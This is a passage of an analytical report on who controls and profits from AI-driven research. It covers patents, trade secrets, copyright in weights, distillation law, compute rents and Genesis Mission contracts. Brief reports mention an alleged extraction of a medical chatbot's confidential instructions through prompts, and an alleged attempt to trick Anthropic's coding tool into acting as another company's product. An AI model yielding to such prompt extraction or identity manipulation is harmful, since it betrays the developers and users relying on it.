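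Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever publishes first, and a company that sells AI models can use that credit to attract customers and staff. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute over credit in September. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any ties to other research on the problem. *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* (Washenko, 2026) called the credit "murky". A similar dispute over a trade secret would decide whether the company could use the discovery at all.

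Publication let other researchers build on the work within weeks. Maier lists three independent efforts that reproduced or extended the matrix result, one of which also showed that this type of argument could not produce a faster method. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method and appeared 25 days after OpenAI released it. These researchers could start from OpenAI's paper, so their speed is weak evidence of how long the method would have stayed secret.

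OpenAI had followed the same policy in May, when it shared an AI-generated disproof. It said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof had already inspired further work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the company released computer-checkable proofs of its ten August results under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone reuse the files, including commercially, and grants users rights to any of the contributor's patents that the files themselves would infringe.

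However, OpenAI did not release the model that produced the October results, so only OpenAI could use it on new problems, even though anyone could use the theorems. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly.

A discovery that saved the company money would be a better test of its willingness to publish. Suppose its model found a way to cut the cost of running its data centres by $2 billion a year, and rivals could not detect the method from outside. Even if the secret lasted only two years on average, it would be worth about $3.4 billion. Publishing the method would give every competitor the same saving.

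## Rights over the models that do the research

OpenAI gave away hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026 but kept the model that had produced them. The model matters more for control of later research. A patent covers one product or method and expires after 20 years, while control of a research model has no set end date and extends to any problem the model might be given, including problems nobody has thought of yet.

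Suppose a model finds 50 useful materials a year and its owner patents them all. If a court made the owner license those patents to anyone who asked, rivals could make every material found so far, but only the owner could use the model to find more. If the model's weights leaked instead, rivals could use it to look for new materials too.

A rival that steals a model's weights might not keep up for long, because it would still need to know how to train the next model. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that the best models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that a durable advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training and feedback from use. The most valuable secrets may therefore be the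 methods for making models.

### Keeping weights and methods secret

Customers of a closed model send questions to the owner's servers and receive answers, but never the weights. US trade secret law can protect the weights and the training methods.

Model weights and training methods are both easy to carry. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A training method can be a single idea, such as a better order for the training data, that a researcher can remember and take to a new employer.

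Courts handle cases about copied files better than cases about remembered ideas. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres. xAI had no such evidence against OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin found xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to take secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Lin did not let it do so again. A company in xAI's position has to describe a plausible theft before it can demand its rival's internal documents, where the proof would usually be.

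Some alleged thefts do not involve an insider. In June 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued its competitor Doximity, alleging that Doximity staff had posed as doctors to get access and then used prompts to extract the chatbot's confidential instructions.

### Whether copyright covers weights

Trade secret protection ends once a model's weights are public, so an owner whose weights leak might turn to copyright. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that copyright would protect the weights in the United States.

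Copyright requires a human author. Developers select a model's training data and method, but an automated process sets its weights, the individual numbers that make up the model. The Copyright Office compares writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think that developers have no more direct control over the weights than someone writing a prompt has over the output. US copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights work much like a procedure for turning questions into answers.

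A developer could claim instead that the weights are a compilation of its training data. But it usually doesn't own most of that data, and the claim could weaken its defense if it is arguing in another case that its model does not store authors' books. Copyright probably does cover the code that runs a model, but a rival can write its own.

The argument for copyright in a model's weights is that developers make many creative choices when they select data and shape the model's behaviour, and that photographers hold copyright even though a camera does the mechanical work. Developers can also benefit from a doubtful claim, because websites usually comply with copyright notices without waiting for a court to decide whether the sender owns the copyright. After Meta's Llama weights leaked in 2023, for example, the company sent the code-sharing site GitHub a notice against a program for downloading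 them.

### Clauses against competing models

Anthropic's terms forbid business customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI and Google have similar clauses. All three let customers own or use the output but restrict one of its most valuable uses.

In automated research, such a clause can block the development of rival models as well as copying. A start-up that has Claude plan and run the experiments for a new general-purpose model may breach Anthropic's terms even if none of Claude's answers enter the new model's training data. Anthropic can use Claude to develop Claude's successor, but a newcomer without a strong model of its own may not be allowed to use Claude to catch up.

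It is also unclear which models count as competing with a provider's own. If a biotechnology company trains a small model on Claude's answers to predict whether molecules are toxic, Anthropic could say that Claude does the same job. Kate Muir, Adam Joinson and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five AI providers and found that the limits on users and researchers differed greatly in how strict and specific they were. A cautious university lawyer may tell staff to avoid projects that a provider would have allowed.

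Most US courts will bind a user who clicked to accept the terms, so a contract usually exists. Henderson and Lemley still think many of these clauses would fail in court, for two reasons.

Under competition law, a company may generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it deals only with customers who promise not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software licence barred the customer from developing a competing program for 99 years. A federal appeals court held that this was copyright misuse and refused to enforce the copyright. That doctrine would not apply directly to an AI company with no copyright to enforce, but Henderson and Lemley expect antitrust claims against no-compete conditions to do better than claims against a plain refusal to sell.

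The second problem is preemption. Federal copyright law overrides rights under state law that are equivalent to copyright, and contracts fall under state law. American appeals courts disagree about when this happens:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on a disc and limited buyers to non-commercial use. Nobody had copyright in the listings, but the Seventh Circuit enforced the limit. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone.
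- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a website that transcribes song lyrics accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The website did not own the lyrics. The Second Circuit held that its contract claim was copyright under another name and rejected it.

An AI company that tries to stop a customer from copying output it does not own is in a position much like that of the lyrics website. The company's best reply is that a promise not to build a competing model differs from a promise not to copy, but that argument raises the competition problem again.

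Two later rulings reached different results on whether copyright law overrides state-law claims against AI companies. In December 2025, a New York federal court held that it overrode a publisher's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself with the publisher's articles (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, 2025). In March 2026, a California federal court let Reddit proceed with claims against Anthropic, including breach of contract, over the use of Reddit users' posts. Crowell & Moring's *California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) attributes that result largely to Reddit's user agreement and technical safeguards. The court sent the case back to a state court, which still has to decide whether Anthropic broke the agreement.

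The Reddit ruling weakens Henderson and Lemley's prediction, especially since most large AI companies are in California. A rival accused of distilling Claude would also now find it harder to argue that copyright law overrides Anthropic's terms. But both rulings concern text that people wrote, so neither decides whether copyright law overrides a contract over text that has no human author.

A clause can be effective even if no court would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no developer had sought damages or a court order under such terms, though some had suspended accounts. For a company that has built its research around one model, a suspended account may be worse than a lawsuit. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose that the law void harmful terms and penalise companies that keep using unenforceable terms.

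### Distillation as a legal question

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer writes many prompts, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce answers like the rest. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the legal dispute arises when the teacher belongs to someone else.

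*License to Distill*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, examines whether distilling a competitor's model is illegal, as Anthropic implied when it accused three Chinese companies of "illicitly" extracting Claude's capabilities. Under US law, that depends heavily on how the company doing the distilling obtained the model's outputs.

| Possible claim | Customer with an honest account | Company that uses false accounts after a ban | Stranger who downloads answers that someone else published |
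|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Breach of contract | Possible, unless copyright law overrides it | Possible, if the owner can find the company and sue it | None |
| Trade secret | Weak | Stronger | Weak |
| Computer-access law | Weak | Stronger | None |

Trade secret law normally lets people study a product they have lawfully obtained, but deception can change that. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor of Compulife, which sells software for comparing insurance quotes, used a bot to collect millions of quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be trade secret theft even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model owner could argue that millions of automated questions extract its secrets in the same way. However, the bot copied part of Compulife's database, while a distilled student model contains no copy of the teacher's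 weights.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to enter a computer system without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to enter a system does not violate the relevant part of the Act just by using the system for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who distils a model therefore probably does not violate the Act. A company that returns under false names after the owner has banned it is more likely to violate it, because in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Act when it kept entering Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

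The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, does little to help model owners because a model's answers mostly have no copyright. In the New York case, Sookman notes, the court also held that OpenAI did not break a lock by ignoring a file that websites use to ask automated programs to stay out.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026 three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had distilled American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says that the companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese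 government's knowledge.

According to the agencies, the companies got around bans on users in China by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations". To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They spread requests over several suppliers so that none would see the whole pattern. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

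The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" in general and object to the scale, the targeting and the evasion. Chinese officials reportedly described the technique similarly in talks with the United States in July, but to defend their companies. An open letter that Willison (2026) quoted in August had already warned policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with misappropriation. The two sides disagree less about the technique than about whether using it in breach of an American company's terms of use is theft.

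Sources also disagree about the effects of distillation. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy. In November 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The published details do not settle this. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so these two models could have contributed only to later versions. Either the agencies' dates or their description must be imprecise.

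Token counts are also a poor measure of how much a rival's answers contributed to a model, because a small amount of good data can have a large effect late in training. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of a rival's answers would be less than 0.1% of the total. But DeepSeek's researchers found that about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, were enough to make much smaller models reason far better.

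A better test would come if American companies manage to block distillation. If distillation is the main cause of the narrow gap, Chinese models should then fall further behind within a generation or two.

### What blocking distillation would cost

The agencies advise AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure could harm honest researchers. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million business accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of distillers but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. A laboratory that sends a million systematic questions about molecules looks suspicious, and it might never learn that the provider had made its answers worse.

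Weak protection against distillation spreads the abilities of models on sale, but it also gives owners less reason to develop new models or sell their strongest ones. Suppose a model costs $1.5 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a year until a rival sells an equally good copy. With a year's lead, the owner makes $500 million. If distillation cuts the lead to six months, the owner loses $500 million. The owner might then spend less on new models, or it might use its best model only for its own research, where rivals can't collect the answers.

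### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must submit before it sells shares to the public. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, summarises what the filing says about threats to the company's technology. Anthropic told investors that other parties had tried to copy, distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models and might continue. They had used both permitted and unpermitted methods, including systematic queries. Anthropic warned that competitors could use the results to launch cheaper products or reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls. It also described its model weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies.

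Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in such a document, so the warnings do not show how much distillation has harmed Anthropic. But they suggest Anthropic does not expect its contracts alone to stop copying. Copying matters a great deal because, as Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's central plan is to have its AI improve its AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

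The filing also shows that a government can override a model owner's control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Customers had no right under any patent or contract to keep using the models.

A few people will hold much of the power within Anthropic. After the share sale, a company organised by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can generally choose a majority of the board.

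### Copyright in training data

Developers also need the right to use the text and images they train models on, most of which belong to others. Copyright law helps determine how much that right costs and which developers can afford it.

In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Baker Botts' *Out of the Shadow Library* discusses the first two rulings on generative AI training, both from 2025. In one, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books, including printed ones it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of millions of pirated copies. In the other, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence, but he suggested that training would often be illegal if it flooded the market with competing works.

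A third ruling went against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' case summaries to train a legal search tool. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* explains that the judge rejected the fair use defence because Ross was building a competing product, but limited the ruling to AI that does not generate content. If other courts follow the ruling, a company that owns the standard data in its field could keep out rivals who need it to train a model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

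Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion in September 2025, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Neal & Leroy's *Reflecting on Key AI Developments of 2025* notes that the settlement covers only past conduct, gives Anthropic no licence for future training, leaves authors free to sue over what its models write, and requires the company to destroy the pirated files.

The money went to authors and publishers, so the settlement spread some of the gains from AI. But only a very rich company could have afforded it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand in late 2026 at $131 billion, about 87 times the settlement. A start-up that had done the same would probably have gone bankrupt.

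Future payments for data could help or hurt newcomers, depending on how developers pay. Suppose a good collection of licensed books, journals and news costs any developer a flat $500 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that annual pace the licence would take less than 1% of its revenue. A newcomer with revenue of $100 million could not afford it. If every developer paid 1% of revenue instead, Anthropic would pay about $670 million a year and the newcomer $1 million. Authors would receive more in total, and the newcomer could enter the market.

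A newcomer that licenses data can still lose access to it. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute between Fastcase, a legal research company, and Alexi, which used Fastcase's data in an AI product. Fastcase ended Alexi's licence and sued, saying the licence did not cover this use. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to forbid it, and asked the court for an emergency order. A start-up that depends on one data owner can be as vulnerable as one that depends on a single model.

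The European Union relies more on a written exception. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Owners cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by universities and similar bodies. The EU's AI Act also requires companies offering general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

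Owners who opt out can charge for a licence, so the European rules may also favour developers with money. Courts still have to decide how far the exception reaches. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics, and that the exception did not cover those copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held under British law that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The difference is especially important for open-weight models, because if weights contain copies of protected works, everyone who hosts or passes on the file may be infringing copyright.

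These rules also make distillation more attractive, because a newcomer that cannot afford licensed books could train on a stronger model's answers, which cost less and mostly have no copyright. The clauses against competing models forbid this, though the companies that wrote them trained their own models on other people's text, often without permission.

### What open-weight models give and withhold

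Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot raise the price, read the prompts or cut off access. Users can retrain the model for their own field and examine how it works. The letter that Willison quotes argues that relying on closed models gives a few providers control of critical technology, and that open weights let many outsiders look for flaws. Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent.

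Developers also have less power to impose terms on users of open-weight models. Some open-weight licences allow almost any use, and DeepSeek released R1 under one that explicitly permits distillation. Others are more restrictive, such as Meta's Llama licences, which require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly repost weights with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the developer's terms, and if copyright does not cover weights, the developer may have no other claim.

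However, the weights do not show how to make the next model. Most developers withhold the training data, much of the training code and the record of failed experiments. A university with the weights can use and modify the model, but it lacks the knowledge to design a better one. Running a model with a trillion weights also takes a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Open-weight models can still limit what the owner of a closed model charges or demands, depending on how far they lag behind closed models. An August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security put the lag of open and Chinese models at "only a few months". That is an opinion, but it fits the research group Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of about three months. Both figures are for general ability, and the gap may be wider on the long, difficult tasks that matter in research.

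The comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the best model on sale, and the leading company's internal model is five months ahead of the one it sells, outsiders who rely on open weights are nine months behind that company. The gap could grow if developers stop releasing their weights, since no law requires them to release any. If US officials are right that distillation explains most of China's progress, blocking it would also widen the gap, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

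## Why owners of compute and laboratories may gain under any rule

Research with an open-weight model requires chips to run it and usually a laboratory to test its output. If the model is free but chips and laboratories are scarce, whoever owns them can charge more. The same could happen if inventions made by AI could not be patented, because someone would still have to test each discovery and turn it into a product.

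### Teece's theory of complementary assets

The economist David Teece described the general pattern in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), a paper on why inventors often earn less than the companies that follow them. One of his examples is the CT scanner, which takes X-ray pictures of slices of the body. EMI, a British music and electronics company, brought it to the United States in 1973, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, later shared a Nobel Prize. But hospitals needed training and quick repairs, which EMI had little experience providing. General Electric already sold X-ray machines to hospitals and had staff to service them. Rivals copied the scanner, and within eight years EMI had left the business.

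Teece used the term "complementary assets" for the things an invention needs to earn money. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, explain that controlling these assets matters more when the invention is easy to imitate. How specialised the assets are also matters. An inventor who needs a warehouse can rent one from many owners, none of whom can demand much, but an inventor who needs the only factory able to make the product is in a much weaker position.

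In the earlier drug example, the drug maker had the factories and could pay for trials, so it kept 95% of sales even though the biotechnology company held the patent. Without a patent, the biotechnology company might have received nothing.

### What automated research needs besides a model

Hydari and Muzaffar point out that general-purpose models can now approximate much specialised work, such as drafting, classification and first-pass reasoning. A company whose product is that kind of work is easy to imitate, so its profits depend more on what else it controls. In automated research, five kinds of asset seem most important:

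- **Compute.** Every use of a model takes some. In AI research, compute is also the laboratory, because the experiments consist of training and running models.
- **Laboratories.** Many companies can run routine chemical tests, but some fields depend on a single facility. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of particle physics, where an AI system with a new theory might need time on the Large Hadron Collider.
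- **Trial capacity.** A drug trial needs clinics, trained staff and willing patients.
- **Data.** A company with records of thousands of past experiments, including failures, can direct a model better than a rival that has only published papers.
- **Distribution.** The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2024 that three companies managed nearly 80% of American prescriptions. A new drug sells poorly if such companies leave it off their lists.

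Hydari and Muzaffar add what they call accountability assets: the evidence, review and sign-off that let someone take responsibility for a result. An AI system may check a company's accounts very well, but investors want an audit firm to vouch for those accounts. Such a task is hard to hand over to AI when checking the output is expensive or when responsibility cannot legally pass to someone else. Drug regulators likewise expect a named company to answer for a trial, so established companies may keep part of their advantage even when a newcomer has the same model and equally good chemists.

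### Dividing a discovery worth 100

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among its contributors. If they join a project one at a time, each can be credited with the value that their arrival adds. This credit depends on the order in which they arrive, so each contributor's Shapley value is their average credit across every possible order.

Suppose a discovery is worth 100 after running costs and requires a model, compute and a laboratory, each with a different owner. Any two of them are worth nothing without the third, so the last owner to join adds the whole 100. Each owner joins last in two of the six possible orders, so if each gets the average of what they add across all six, each gets 33.3.

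If a second company has an equally good model, there are four owners, who can arrive in 24 orders. A model owner adds 100 only if compute and the laboratory are already there and the other model is not, which happens in two orders. Each model owner gets 2/24 of 100, or 8.3. The compute owner and the laboratory owner each complete the project in ten orders, so they get 41.7 each. If the model is free to everyone, only compute and the laboratory need to be paid for, and their owners get 50 each.

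| Models available | Each model owner | Compute owner | Laboratory owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Two, equally good | 8.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Free to everyone | 0 | 50 | 50 |

This table leaves out the public. We can represent the public by adding a buyer, such as a national health service, that would pay up to 100 for the discovery. The owners need the buyer as much as they need one another, so at first the three owners and the buyer get 25 each. The table below shows how these shares change as each asset becomes available to everyone at cost.

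| Available to everyone at cost | Buyer | Model owner | Compute owner | Laboratory owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Models | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Models and compute | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Models, compute and laboratories | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opening the models takes 25 from the model owner. The buyer gets a third of that, and the owners of compute and the laboratory get the rest. The buyer receives the full benefit only once every scarce asset has several competing suppliers. The order of the rows is arbitrary. If chips became plentiful while one company still had the only good model, compute owners would lose in the same way.

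Real bargaining can be harsher than these figures suggest. Two owners of equally good models who compete on price might cut their prices to cost and earn no profit, instead of 8.3 each. The Shapley value is better read as a measure of how hard each contributor is to replace.

A larger share can also be worth less money. If abolishing patents let rivals copy the discovery and cut its earnings from 100 to 60, the owners of compute and the laboratory would split the 60 between them when the model is free. Each would get 30, less than the 33.3 they started with. Laboratory owners who pay for trials so still have reason to want patents or protection for their trial data.

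Tomašev and colleagues suggest paying contributors in a similar way. Software would record every step of a project and automatically divide the royalties among the data provider, the model developer and the human expert who directed the work. They concede that calculating each contribution exactly may be infeasible. With 20 contributors there are about a million possible groups, and someone would have to estimate what each could have discovered on its own.

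### Who owns AI compute

Companies own most of the computing power used for AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and colleagues compiled a list of 500 large AI computing systems. Companies held about 80% of the total performance in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips, and its hardware had cost about $7 billion, far more than a university could spend. These shares are rough because the list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing power and companies have built a great deal since.

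Some of the profit from a data centre goes to the companies that supply its chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had sales of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 75%, which is the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

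Compute owners also have stakes in model owners. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, which rents computing from both, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's business in October 2025. If competition between models reduces the value of those shares, the cloud companies may recover part of the loss by renting out more chips.

### Whether compute stays scarce

The Shapley example assumes that nobody else can supply the compute. A rent, in economics, is the extra income an owner earns because an asset is scarce. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) argues that a fixed stock of compute does not guarantee a lasting rent, because a rent lasts only if users keep reaching a limit on total output.

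Suppose the world's data centres can run 500 large research projects a year. Each costs $4 million to run, and the 500th-highest bidder would pay $10 million. The price settles at about $10 million, which leaves the owners a rent of $6 million per project. Better software then cuts the running cost to $1 million, with two possible results:

- If the data centres can still run only 500 projects, the price stays at $10 million and the rent rises to $9 million per project.
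- If the same software lets them run 2,000 projects and users want only 1,000, some capacity sits idle. Competition pushes the price down towards $1 million and the rent disappears, although nobody has built or scrapped a single chip.

Song's mathematical version of the second case uses a standard production formula:

X = A × K^η × Z^(1−η)

Here X is output, K is the stock of compute, Z is spending on other inputs, A is productivity and η is the weight of compute in production. In a competitive market, compute earns a rent of η/(1−η) times Z. If users want a fixed amount of output, higher productivity reduces the other inputs needed to produce it, so both Z and the rent fall. When η is one half, doubling productivity cuts the rent to a quarter.

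In Song's simulations of this case, the rent fell from 64.28 units to almost zero. With a hard limit on output, the rent rose from 445.50 to 606.53. These figures come from an invented economy and are not forecasts. Song also assumes competitive pricing and warns that a company with market power could keep prices above cost even with spare capacity.

Which case fits research depends on how much demand for it grows as its price falls. If laboratories can test only 1,000 molecules a year, a model's ten-millionth suggestion is worth very little. Companies might still pay for more compute to choose those 1,000 better, but at some point laboratory capacity limits research more than compute does, and laboratory owners gain most. Mathematics and AI research need little or no physical testing, so demand for compute in those fields could keep growing for much longer.

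In a second simulation, the lasting rent comes from AI models and other intellectual property rather than from compute. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that buys AI from a foreign company. The company's rent is about 13% of the country's output. That share roughly doubles if the company's pricing power grows as automation spreads, and approaches half of output if AI-run businesses also displace ordinary ones. Compute earns only a normal return in the long run because investors keep building more of it. Moving most of the servers abroad barely changes the results.

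This contradicts the idea that compute owners gain most, largely because of the assumptions. Wossnig gives the model owner a fixed markup of a quarter of the value added in work such as research and office tasks, and treats compute as equipment that anyone can build. The simulation does not test whether competing models would remove the markup. Song instead assumes a hard limit on compute, so nobody can add capacity. In practice, new power stations and chip factories take years to build, while a model's owner probably cannot keep a large markup for long if rivals match the model within months. The owner of a model far ahead of the rest could keep one.

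Wossnig's results also suggest how a model owner might come to control the other assets. If nobody taxes the rent and the foreign company invests all of it in the country, the company ends up owning about 70% of the country's capital, which could include laboratories and data centres. If it instead spends all the rent on goods to take home, it ends up owning none.

### Public compute

When compute is scarce, governments can buy it and share it with researchers. The United States has the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, the European Union funds supercomputers through a joint programme, and Canada subsidises access to compute. Tomašev and colleagues support such schemes partly because some institutions have far more compute than others. Shared compute could let a university that cannot pay commercial prices use AI systems on its own research problems.

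They also warn that public compute may only subsidise private research if the rules on who owns the results stay the same. They describe a long-standing pattern of "public risk, private reward", especially in medicine, where governments fund the early science and companies later sell the products. AI could make this worse because companies train models partly on public databases and published papers, and may then patent what the models find. The authors work at Google DeepMind, part of a company that owns both models and compute, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

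In the Shapley example, if a government supplies the compute and asks for no share of the gains, the model owner and the laboratory owner get 50 each instead of 33.3. Taxpayers pay for the compute, and the two private owners split its share. If the government instead asked for the compute owner's 33.3, the other two would get 33.3 each, as they would with a private compute owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using part of the royalties from publicly supported discoveries to pay for more public compute, and requiring affordable prices for important products.

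Public compute may not be independent of private owners either. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip designer AMD to build two supercomputers. Reuters reported that the department would host the machines, the companies would supply them and pay the capital costs, and both would share the computing power. In a March 2026 presentation, the Department of Energy (2026) said its computing centres were expanding through public-private partnerships.

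### The Genesis Mission's ownership rules

The Energy Department's largest effort in automated research is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one platform. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Energy Secretary to set clear policies on who owns and may license the results, "including innovations arising from AI-directed experiments".

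Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point out that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal powers, and that this one left open who could use the mission's platform. Congress had separately given the Department of Energy $150 million, available until September 2026, for closely related work on AI models. Private pledges have since been much larger. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Credits help researchers now, but they may also lead them to build their work around one supplier's products.

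Many companies also take part in the research. Universities led 168 of the Genesis Mission projects chosen in July, national laboratories led 87 and companies led 19, but 157 companies were involved in some way (Wagner, 2026, *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects*). The first-year total is 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

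In July 2026 the Department of Energy published sample contracts for one of the mission's funding calls (*Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, 2026). These are starting points for negotiation, so individual projects may end up with different terms.

| Result | Who owns it | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Patentable invention | The company or university that made it | A free, permanent licence for government use, and the right to require licences to others in certain cases |
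| Data, open version | The recipient may claim copyright | Unlimited rights in everything delivered |
| Data, proprietary version | The recipient may claim copyright and mark new data and models as protected | Unlimited rights once the protection period ends |
| AI model built in the project | Whoever developed it, or the partners jointly | A licence whose scope depends on the option the partners choose |

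The government may require the owner of an invention to license it to others, for example if the owner is not developing it or is failing to meet a health need. Products based on an invention must generally be made in the United States, and an owner who breaks this rule can lose the patent without compensation. For two years after a project ends, recipients need approval before giving foreign-controlled organisations rights in the results, but they may still release the results to everyone under a free licence.

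The patent terms include no royalty for the government, so most of the private return stays with the recipient. If a project led to a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, the government might be able to have it made for military hospitals, but other patients would pay whatever the owner charged. A company that works with a national laboratory also gets an option to negotiate an exclusive licence, for a particular use, on inventions the laboratory makes. These terms do little to address the risk that Tomašev and colleagues warn about.

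The public gets more from results that are research tools. The government's free licence explicitly covers using inventions to develop and distribute AI models for science. In one version of the contract for work with national laboratories, the partners agree to release the models they build, including the weights, under an open-source licence, but other versions let them keep the models private.

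When a project adapts a commercial model, the original model's owner may keep control of the adapted version. One option in the sample contracts gives the adapted weights to the partner that developed them, subject to the original model's licence. A university could therefore own the weights of a publicly funded model and still need a company's permission to share them.

The contracts only partly carry out the order's instruction on AI-directed experiments. Their patent terms are a lightly modified version of the standard federal clause, which covers inventions that are or may be patentable. A molecule that no human conceived might not be covered, in which case the government would have no patent licence. The sample data agreement partly fills this gap by giving ownership of prompts and model outputs to whichever partner develops them, but it settles ownership only between the partners.

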